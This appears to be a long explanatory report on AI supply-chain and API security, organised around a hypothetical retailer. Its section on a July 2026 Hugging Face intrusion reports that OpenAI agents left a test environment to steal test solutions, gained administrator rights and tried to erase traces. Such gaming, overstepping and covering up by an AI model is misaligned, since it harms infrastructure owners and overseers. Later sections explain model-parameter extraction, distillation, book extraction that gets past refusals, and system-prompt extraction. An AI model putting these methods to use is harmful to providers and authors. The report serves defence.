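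Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing the warning at download. Many frameworks fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so adding it there could reach developers who never look at the model's page. But developers would also see the false alarms, and if a third of downloads triggered a warning, they would soon switch the warnings off.

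## What happens when the marketplace itself is broken into?

Verified marks, scan results and model files all reach Pellow through Hugging Face, so they are only as trustworthy as Hugging Face's servers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into some of those servers by uploading malicious datasets.

### Why a marketplace runs strangers' files

Hugging Face automatically opens many of the files it hosts, which a site that only stored files would not need to do. When someone uploads a dataset, a worker (a program that takes jobs from a queue) reads it so that visitors can preview the first rows. Other services convert files from one format to another. Spaces (hosted apps) run code that their authors wrote, and the site can also run some models so people can try them without downloading anything.

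Each of these services brings a stranger's file onto Hugging Face's machines, where a malicious pickle file or script threatens the company as well as its users. There are too many files for people to check by hand first. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) lists more than 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications besides the models. Many customers' jobs also share the same machines, because a separate computer for each would cost too much, so an attacker who escapes from one job may reach other customers' private files.

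One of three warnings for Hugging Face in 2024 came from HiddenLayer, which found a weakness in a service that converted pickle models to safetensors. The service had to load the unsafe pickle file before it could write the safe one, so a malicious model could run code during the conversion. HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could steal the conversion bot's token and use it to propose changes to other people's models under the bot's trusted name.

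Soon afterwards, the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model to the Hugging Face service that runs models for visitors. The model's code obtained credentials that could have given access to other customers' private models. In May, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its Spaces platform and might have read some of the passwords and keys that application owners stored there.

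### The intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, and its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a technical timeline on 27 July. The intruders were OpenAI models that had left a test environment. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test by stealing its solutions.

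Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions. The daily counts in the table come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary of the second post.

| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entry, then spread to several clusters |
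| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, removing traces |

The total number of actions overstates the damage. About 4,900 came before the weekend of the break-in, and the security company Elastic notes that the agents often repeated steps that had already worked.

#### Isolation of the dataset workers

The dataset loader had a list of permitted web addresses, which, according to Elastic, blocked the agents' early attempts to reach an internal cloud service. But the list covered only remote addresses. The agents uploaded a dataset that referred to files on the worker's own disk, and the worker returned the contents of those files as if they were data. This exposed the worker's source code and several passwords and tokens before the agents had run any code.

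They did that with a second trick. The loader filled in a template supplied with the dataset and, like older versions of `llama-cpp-python`, did not restrict what the template could do in Python. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 workers.

Hugging Face has closed both routes, but its loader still has to read files from strangers, and researchers keep finding new flaws in loaders. A safer design would start a new, isolated worker for each dataset, give it no other files, and destroy it afterwards, so that an attacker who could read everything on the worker would find little besides their own upload.

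Destroying workers isn't enough by itself, because an intruder can copy a password in seconds and use it long after the worker is gone. Workers therefore shouldn't hold any valuable passwords.

#### Credentials within a worker's reach

A preview worker only needs to read one dataset and save one preview, but Hugging Face's workers could reach far more. The agents took some of their credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives each machine the credentials it needs to identify itself. They used these to impersonate the machine and request further tokens. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked the workers' access to this service across the cluster only after the incident. Wiz had already used the same kind of service in 2024 to get further into Hugging Face's systems.

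The agents also found a key to the company's private network, which let them reach 181 devices. Another credential let them change source code. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) recommends that processing workers not have broad access to cloud credentials or cluster-wide tokens. If a worker's only credential could read one dataset and write one preview, an intruder who stole it would gain very little. This requires extra engineering, since another service has to issue a separate credential for every job.

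#### Separation between clusters

Hugging Face divides its machines into several clusters, which should stop an intruder in one from controlling the others. On Saturday evening, the agents broke through that separation in less than three hours:

1. At 19:53 UTC, they started a job with full control of the machine it ran on. They later had jobs on eleven machines that restarted themselves.
2. At 21:23, they connected one of those machines to the company's private network.
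3. At 22:43, they used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights in several clusters.

The credential belonged to a connector that several clusters shared, and a setup error had put the connector's account in a group with unlimited rights, so the last step needed no new flaw. OpenAI describes narrower access, saying the agents gained administrator rights in one connected cluster and started a privileged job in another. The two companies worked from different records, and the public reports do not resolve the difference.

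Separate clusters need separate accounts, or one stolen password can give access to them all. Someone also has to check regularly which accounts have administrator rights, because an error like this causes no visible trouble until an attacker finds it. Hugging Face says it has introduced stricter admission controls, the rules about which jobs a cluster will accept. These can reject a job that asks for control of the whole machine, as the agents' jobs did.

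#### Short-lived tokens

The agents found a key that one of Hugging Face's systems used to sign its tokens. A token that expires within minutes is less useful to a thief than a permanent password, but with the key the agents could make new, valid tokens whenever they liked.

A company can prevent this by keeping the signing key in a separate service that signs tokens but never reveals the key. If a key does leak, replacing it immediately makes every forged token useless.

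Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the agents had taken and began replacing others as a precaution. The agents had scrambled much of what they copied, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The team found the rest after working out the scrambling method. Hosted models had blocked the analysis, so the team used an open-weight one.

#### Alerts at the weekend

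About two-thirds of the recorded actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday. The last came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut the agents' network access. By then the agents had held administrator rights for nearly 40 hours.

Hugging Face credits its AI-assisted detection system with discovering the break-in. Noze adds that several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but Hugging Face's systems rated them too low and did not connect them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page staff within minutes on any day of the week, but a warning that is rated too low would still wait until Monday.

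### What the agents reached, and what they left alone

Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets. The datasets' names and contents suggest that they held challenges and solutions for the test. The agents also read an internal database behind the dataset previews, which included records of search queries. According to noze, network logs rule out large-scale copying.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent reconstruction published later, in September, reports that the agents also searched the company's Slack.

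Changing a popular model would have been far more serious than reading these files. At the download rate of the ninth most popular model in the 2023 study of model reuse, a malicious version online for two and a half days would have had about 575,000 downloads, more than 200 times the total for the five malicious models malspark found in November. Many of those downloads would come from programs that automatically request the newest version, so the attacker would not have to fool anyone with a fake name or an inflated download count.

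An attack through a software library could have spread even further. Downloads of the vulnerable Transformers versions averaged about 1.2 million a day. If the agents had also had access to that library's source code and a malicious change had passed review, the attack would have reached people who had never chosen a suspicious model.

There are several reasons to think that none of this happened:

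- Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces.
- Its published packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) matched their expected hashes.
- A review of its source code found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated build steps.
- The agents were after test solutions, and altering a public model would not have helped them.

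The matching hashes are the strongest evidence, provided that Hugging Face kept the expected values where the agents could not change them. The log review is weaker evidence because Swarm traces found that the agents had tried to remove signs of their work. Noze also points out that the timeline is the victim's own account, without independent forensic confirmation. Hugging Face had brought in outside specialists, but that isn't the same as a published outside audit.

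Users can check some of this themselves. If Pellow recorded the hashes of its model's files before July, it can download the same commit again and compare the hashes. Many other people have old copies of popular models, so someone would probably have noticed a lasting change to a popular model by now. A change that lasted a few hours, or one to an obscure model, would be harder to find.

By the same reasoning, only some of Pellow's precautions would survive a worse break-in. An intruder who controlled the site could alter scan results and verified marks, and might send different files under a familiar commit number. A publisher's signature would still work, because Hugging Face doesn't hold the publisher's private key. A private mirror of files Pellow had approved before the break-in would also still work.

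Pellow also has a token for its own Hugging Face account. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their tokens and review recent activity. The agents had used tokens that users had exposed on the internet, and OpenAI reports that the agents found 14 in a single public dataset on Hugging Face. Those tokens belonged to accounts that could upload and change files. Replacing a token takes a few minutes, but Pellow also has to find every program that uses the old one.

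### Dependence on one hub

Huang says more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face. These figures don't show how many could work without it. A company with its own copies could keep running its current models through a long outage, but it would have trouble getting new models or security fixes.

Other marketplaces, such as ModelScope and Kaggle, help in an outage only if the publisher has uploaded the same model there and users can confirm that the files match. Each extra source also gives attackers another place to plant a fake, as they did on ModelScope in the Qwen2 campaign.

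A hub's owner also decides which models remain available. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in October Hugging Face removed a model advertised for cyberattacks but left similar ones online without explaining why. A business whose model is clearly unsuited to cyberattacks has little to fear from such decisions, but a security researcher who studies these models might want a private copy.

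In September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale has not closed. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the target. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and not require Nvidia's hardware.

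The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Reuters based that report on two unnamed people, and CNBC separately confirmed that there was an inquiry. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects Hugging Face's neutrality to be the central issue in both the American and European reviews.

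Nvidia's ownership could strengthen or weaken security. Huang promises to strengthen Hugging Face's infrastructure, and a richer owner could pay for better isolation and more weekend staff. But Nvidia already runs the NGC catalogue and develops the NeMo toolkit. If it connected these systems to Hugging Face through shared accounts, a single stolen credential could give an attacker access to more of the supply chain than it could in July.

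## What can be copied or extracted by querying a model API?

The model behind Pellow's hosted API never passes through a marketplace, and its weights stay with the provider, but anyone with an account can collect its answers. An attacker may try to recover the model's parameters from them, and a competitor may use them to train the model's capabilities into another model. Answers can also reveal passages of training data or hidden instructions such as a system prompt.

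These attacks need very different numbers of queries. One conversation may be enough to get a system prompt, while companies have sent millions of requests to copy a model's skills. Limiting queries therefore helps a lot against large-scale copying but does almost nothing to protect a system prompt.

### Parameters

Before a language model generates the next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to get the scores, z = Wh.

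The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden vector of only 4,096 numbers, so its 32,000 scores can't vary independently. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this constraint to extract precise information about a commercial model's parameters from its API, which nobody had done before.

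Suppose a model has a six-word vocabulary and a hidden size of two. An attacker sends it three prompts and sees the last three columns of this table, but not W or the hidden vectors.

| Word | Row of W (secret) | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bike | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| chain | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| wheel | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| brake | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
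| pedal | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| bell | 0, 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The attacker can work out the hidden size as follows:

1. Column B is not a multiple of column A, so the hidden vector has at least two numbers.
2. The attacker looks for multipliers a and b that make column C from the other two. "Bike" gives a + 3b = 5 and "chain" gives 2a + b = 5, so a = 2 and b = 1.
3. The same multipliers give the right score for the other four words. For "brake", 2 × 4 + 7 = 15.
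4. Every further prompt also turns out to be a mixture of columns A and B, so the hidden size is two.

Columns A and B also give the attacker a copy of W with its columns mixed together, because each is W multiplied by a hidden vector that the attacker doesn't know.

On a real model, the attacker sends thousands of prompts and counts the independent columns until further prompts add no more. Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

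No commercial API showed all the scores, but OpenAI's gave enough to reconstruct them. It reported the log probabilities (scores on a shifted scale) of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the score of any token they chose, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token and subtracted the boost. They did this with OpenAI's permission, at these costs:

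| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found, but withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found, but withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

W is only the last layer of the model, and the researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers before it. Even unmixing the columns of W would be expensive. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain that a model's scores lie on a many-dimensional ellipse, whose shape reveals most of what the mixing hides. Collecting enough scores to find the ellipse would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. They extrapolate that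 calculating the larger model's ellipse from those scores would then take thousands of years.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Ellis, Wang and colleagues report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) that most commercial providers now reveal at most the score of the token the model chose, and no longer offer logit bias. These restrictions also affect honest customers, because developers used logit bias to keep answers within a fixed format, and scores can help show when a model is unsure. Pellow, for example, might have sent low-scoring answers to a member of staff. Carlini and colleagues suggested milder restrictions, such as a list of tokens the model must not use, or a rule against combining logit bias with scores in one request. That rule would have made their attack about ten times more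 expensive without stopping it.

Ellis and colleagues then showed that an API that returns only one score per token still reveals information about the model. Their method, NightVision, sends strange prompts, such as mixtures of scripts and emoji, up to a million times each. No next token is much more likely than the rest, so the model picks a different one almost every time, and the API returns its score. Once enough tokens have appeared under enough prompts, the researchers can fill in a table like the one above.

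On 32 open models, NightVision's estimate of the hidden size was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. By also timing the responses, which is better classed as an attack on the server, the researchers estimated the total number of parameters to within about 53% for models with more than three billion. The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times the cost of the 2024 attack. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is $400,000. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and the researchers ran the models themselves, so the method may do worse on a busy commercial service.

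An attacker may not need scores to estimate a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates it from answers to 1,400 obscure factual questions, such as the exact year an organisation was founded. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and larger models can store more. Comparing the model's number of correct answers with those of open models therefore gives a rough estimate of its size.

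### Capabilities

A competitor rarely needs a model's original parameters if it can train another model to do the same work. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. The student learns from these answers as it would from any other text, and it may differ from the teacher in design and size.

Someone copying a model can use ordinary questions, because a good training question is also one that a customer might ask. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt, similar to those the company has seen, that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Pellow could send that prompt to analyse its sales. Anthropic considered it suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated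 accounts.

A small number of answers can also be useful for training another model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, which is fewer than many honest businesses request. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Chinese model further.

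#### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. It said the companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and working through long tasks.

DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Developers can train a student model on grades as well as examples, by having it attempt answers and adjusting its weights according to the grades. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

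The three campaigns together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account

A shop's chatbot could easily send that many in a week. The next table shows how a lower limit per account would have affected the whole campaign.

| Limit per account | Exchanges possible from 24,000 accounts | Accounts needed for 16 million exchanges |
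|---|---|---|
| 667 (the actual average) | 16 million | 24,000 |
| 100 | 2.4 million | 160,000 |
| 7 | 168,000 | About 2.3 million |

A limit of seven exchanges per account would still have allowed slightly more exchanges than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and no business could use an API with that limit. Exchanges per account also varied widely from the average. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts. If it used 500, each would have averaged about 6,800 exchanges. A per-account limit would have slowed Moonshot more than a company with thousands of accounts, at least until Moonshot opened more.

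Opening more accounts isn't hard, because resellers make a business of selling access to Claude in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic has not published this evidence, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But other providers have made similar reports. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini.

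#### The dispute over Chinese models

The US government made the same accusation in April, when a White House memo blamed groups based mostly in China for copying American models through proxy accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memo also mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies used providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

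The advisory gives little evidence for that last claim, and some of its details are odd. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download, so Moonshot could use it without getting past a provider's controls.

Distillation itself is legal, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using answers to build competing models, but breaching them isn't necessarily a crime. When US officials raised the subject at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment.

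People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The more than 300 documents that Reuters reviewed show that distillation is widespread in Chinese industry, but not how much it improved any leading model. Measuring that would require retraining the same model without the distilled answers, which only the companies could do.

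### Training data

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to count this as extraction, because shorter matches can be common phrases or coincidences.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers had to send many randomly altered copies of the first instruction until one got through. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results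 for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Follow-up requests | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a fair ranking. They mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, yet most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. The result is strong evidence that a commercial model can reproduce a whole famous book, but it doesn't show how many books a model could reproduce. Providers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

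#### A dispute about short matches

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reported more extensive extraction with a different method. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Some models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book by the researchers' measure, and the longest unbroken passages exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors.

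Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the 85–90% figure is invalid. Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text but objects to how this test counts it:

- It counts matches of only five words, such as "two cups on the table".
- The model writes 100 versions of every passage, about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so chance matches accumulate.
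- A phrase that matches once counts everywhere it appears in the book.
- The summaries follow the original sentence by sentence and may give away some of its wording.
- The paper doesn't report what the experiments cost, so nobody can judge whether an ordinary reader would bother.

The first objection has a large effect on the paper's results. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on another, the models covered 48.5% of a book on average. But in the paper's own breakdown, matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of that coverage, and passages of 50 words or more made up only 5.6%, or about 2.7% of a book. All matches of 20 words or more covered 5.7% of a book, so the usual 37-word minimum would give an average of roughly 3% to 6%.

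However, chance and leaked wording don't explain all the matches. GPT-4o without fine-tuning received the same kind of summaries, but its matches covered only 7.4% of the books and none was longer than 26 words. The current version of the paper also compares the test books with unrelated books and finds far fewer matches. Coverage of a few books remains high even without the short matches. Long passages from fine-tuned GPT-4o covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, a children's novel.

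#### Was a text in the training data?

Membership inference is a way to test whether a particular text was in a model's training data, even if the model can't recite it. Someone might use it to show that a company trained on a pirated book, or to learn that Pellow's tickets include a letter from a particular customer. One approach checks whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability, which is harder if the API doesn't return probabilities.

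A long exact match is the most convincing evidence that a model was trained on a text. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a model can't write out a hundred words of a novel by chance, so the passage must have been in its training data. But models memorise only part of their training data, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that a company didn't use a book.

Extraction also doesn't show which copy the company used, since people quote famous books all over the web. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for exact copies of the passages their models had produced. They found no match for about 90% of those over 150 words, which suggests that the models learned from complete books. The search would miss copies with small differences, though, so more of the passages may be on the web.

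Weaker evidence that a model was trained on a text needs a good comparison. If a tester compares old books that the model may have been trained on with new books that it can't have been, the test may detect only that the new books mention recent events or use newer language. Ahmed and colleagues included a novel published after the models' training had ended, and as expected, none of the four models could continue it. This checks their method, but a single book can't show how often the method gives a false result.

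Pellow's greatest risk comes from its own fine-tuned model. A customer could type the start of a typical complaint and see whether the assistant completes it with someone else's name and address. Pellow can reduce that risk by removing personal details from the tickets before training on them. A filter on the answers would catch some leaks, but it might also stop the assistant from confirming a customer's own address.

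### Hidden instructions

A system prompt is easier to extract than training data because it is in the model's context during every conversation. An attacker can ask for the prompt itself, a summary or translation of it, or a list of topics the assistant must avoid.

*Just Ask* (2026) describes an AI agent that tries different ways of asking an assistant for its system prompt and learns which work. The researchers tested it on five commercial assistants and scored how closely the extracted text matched the real prompt in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The agent averaged 0.703, compared with 0.420 to 0.606 for three earlier methods. It scored 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant whose prompt is public, so anyone can check that result. Some extracted prompts contained the assistant's safety rules, which an attacker could study for gaps.

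The simplest defence is to add an instruction not to reveal the prompt. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that such an instruction greatly weakened the attacks it tested, but none of those attacks was designed to get around a defence. In *Just Ask*, a defence written with knowledge of the attack reduced extraction quality by only 18.4%. If an attacker is persistent, Pellow should expect a result closer to the one in *Just Ask*.

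Pellow could also block any answer that resembles its system prompt. But the prompt contains the returns policy, so the filter might block a correct answer about returns. It could also miss a translated copy of the prompt. Pellow would be safer assuming that the prompt will leak, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise, and enforcing refund limits in ordinary software that the model can't change.

### What the controls cost honest customers

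Rate limits are most useful against NightVision. An account limited to 10 million tokens a day would need more than a century to collect 400 billion. The limits do much less to protect books and almost nothing to protect a system prompt. Ahmed and colleagues needed only 52 follow-up requests to get most of a book from Grok 3. Honest API customers notice the limits when they are busiest. If Pellow's assistant reached its daily limit during a spring sale, it would stop answering just as shoppers had the most questions.

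Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened them for student, security research and start-up programmes, which attackers had often used to get accounts. Applicants to these programmes are the least likely to have company paperwork ready, so some will wait longer or give up. Sign-up checks don't stop an attacker who uses a stolen key or rents access from a verified customer.

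Traffic analysis looks for patterns across accounts, such as repeated prompts, shared payment methods and activity that starts and stops together. It is the only one of these controls that addresses what distinguishes distillation from normal use. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing records between companies. But a legitimate business can look similar, as Pellow does when it sends thousands of requests a week with the same system prompt, all about one narrow subject. The provider also has to store and examine customers' prompts, and sharing records with other companies exposes customers' data to more people.

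The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspicious accounts, so that the answers are less useful for training. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing it and has no reason to appeal, whereas they would notice if their account were suspended. The advisory also says that the Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect such tampering, so honest customers may be less likely to notice it than those companies are.

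Many providers hide a model's full reasoning and show only the answer or a summary, because the reasoning is valuable training material. This makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also takes away one way for customers to investigate mistakes. If the API model wrongly tells someone that a wheel fits their bicycle, Pellow's staff can't see where it went wrong.

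A text watermark slightly changes how a model chooses its words, which leaves a statistical pattern that the provider can detect in a long enough text. It can't prevent copying, but at best it helps a provider prove later that a student learned from its model, if the student picked up the pattern. Translating the answers before training, as the Shanghai researchers did, or rewording them could weaken the pattern. The watermark may also make the wording slightly less natural for customers. Short answers and computer code leave little room for a pattern because often only one token is right.

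Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipse in a model's scores as a signature instead. The ellipse is already present, so the provider doesn't have to change the model's wording, and forging it for a large model is impractical. But it appears only in the full set of scores, which providers now hide to protect their models' parameters.

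## How are API accounts, keys and fine-tuning services abused?

A thief who copies Pellow's API key can use it from any computer unless Pellow has restricted the key. The provider sees what looks like a paying customer, so the thief doesn't need false accounts like those in the distillation campaigns.

### How keys leak

Programmers accidentally publish API keys and Hugging Face tokens in their code. Deleting them from the code later doesn't help much, because a Git repository keeps old versions. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, counted 1,275,105 for AI services on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Many of these may never have worked. In files that connect AI assistants to outside tools, GitGuardian confirmed only 2,117 of 24,008 credentials as valid.

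Leaked keys can keep working for years. GitGuardian retested credentials of all kinds that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Even people who work for security agencies can leak credentials. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had kept a public repository with credentials for several highly privileged government cloud accounts.

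A key can also leak through an app. If Pellow's phone app called the API directly, every copy would contain the key, which anyone could read by unpacking the app. The app should send questions to Pellow's own server, which adds the key and forwards them to the API.

Infostealers are malware that copies credentials from infected computers. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined data from 5,871 infected machines, posted online in August. The data contained dozens of valid API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI services. A session token keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip both the password and the second login check.

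### Who sells the access and who pays

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers who stole cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models, and found signs that they were reselling the access. Sysdig called the practice LLMjacking. The seller usually runs a proxy, a server that receives a buyer's prompt, attaches a stolen key and forwards the prompt to the provider. The buyer never sees the key, and the seller can switch to another one if the owner cancels it.

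Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) examined a proxy that charged $30 for 30 days of access. It held 36 keys, and in four and a half days its users consumed 2.2 billion tokens, worth almost $50,000 by Sysdig's estimate. A reseller that paid for those tokens would need about 1,650 subscribers to cover the cost. Claude 3 Opus accounted for nearly $39,000 of the total. The proxy reached that model through Amazon's cloud and listed only one Amazon key, so a single Amazon customer may have been billed for most of the usage.

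Some thieves increase the damage by changing the victim's settings. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that attackers switched on models the account's owner had not enabled and turned off the logs that record prompts. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day. Kirk describes two actual bills, one for $25,000 and one for nearly $1 million.

Most of the prompts that Sysdig collected in 2024 were for role play. Clark (2026) later reported in *LLMjacking evolved* that attackers were using stolen access to build AI tools for hacking. Investigators may first trace such an attack to the company whose key the attacker used.

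Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used them to access accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. Some members wrote tools to bypass the services' safeguards. Others adapted and sold the tools, and buyers used them to make illegal content, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

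Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Members began blaming one another, and some sent Microsoft's lawyers information about the rest. The case disrupted one group but doesn't seem to have affected the wider market much. In September 2026, Kirk still found sellers offering access at 70% to 90% below the official price.

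Some of that cheap access comes from free credits rather than stolen keys. One service collected $100 sign-up credits from Amazon's cloud and had nearly 900 active users. The cloud company bears the cost of free credits, whereas customers are billed for the use of their stolen keys.

### A day's bill, with and without a cap

Suppose a proxy gets Pellow's key and uses it at the busiest rate Sysdig recorded in 2024, 61,000 requests in three hours. Each request sends 2,000 tokens and receives 500. The price is $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received, the rates Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5 at its launch in November 2025.

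- cost of one request: 2,000 × $5 ÷ 1,000,000 + 500 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0225
- requests in a day: 61,000 × 8 = 488,000
- bill for the day: 488,000 × $0.0225 = $10,980

With a cap of $100 a day, the provider would stop answering after about 4,400 requests, or 13 minutes. Pellow would lose $100 instead of $10,980, but its assistant couldn't use the hosted model until the next day. If Pellow gave each program its own key and cap, a key leaked from a test program wouldn't stop the shop's assistant. An email alert without a cap would help only if someone read it quickly.

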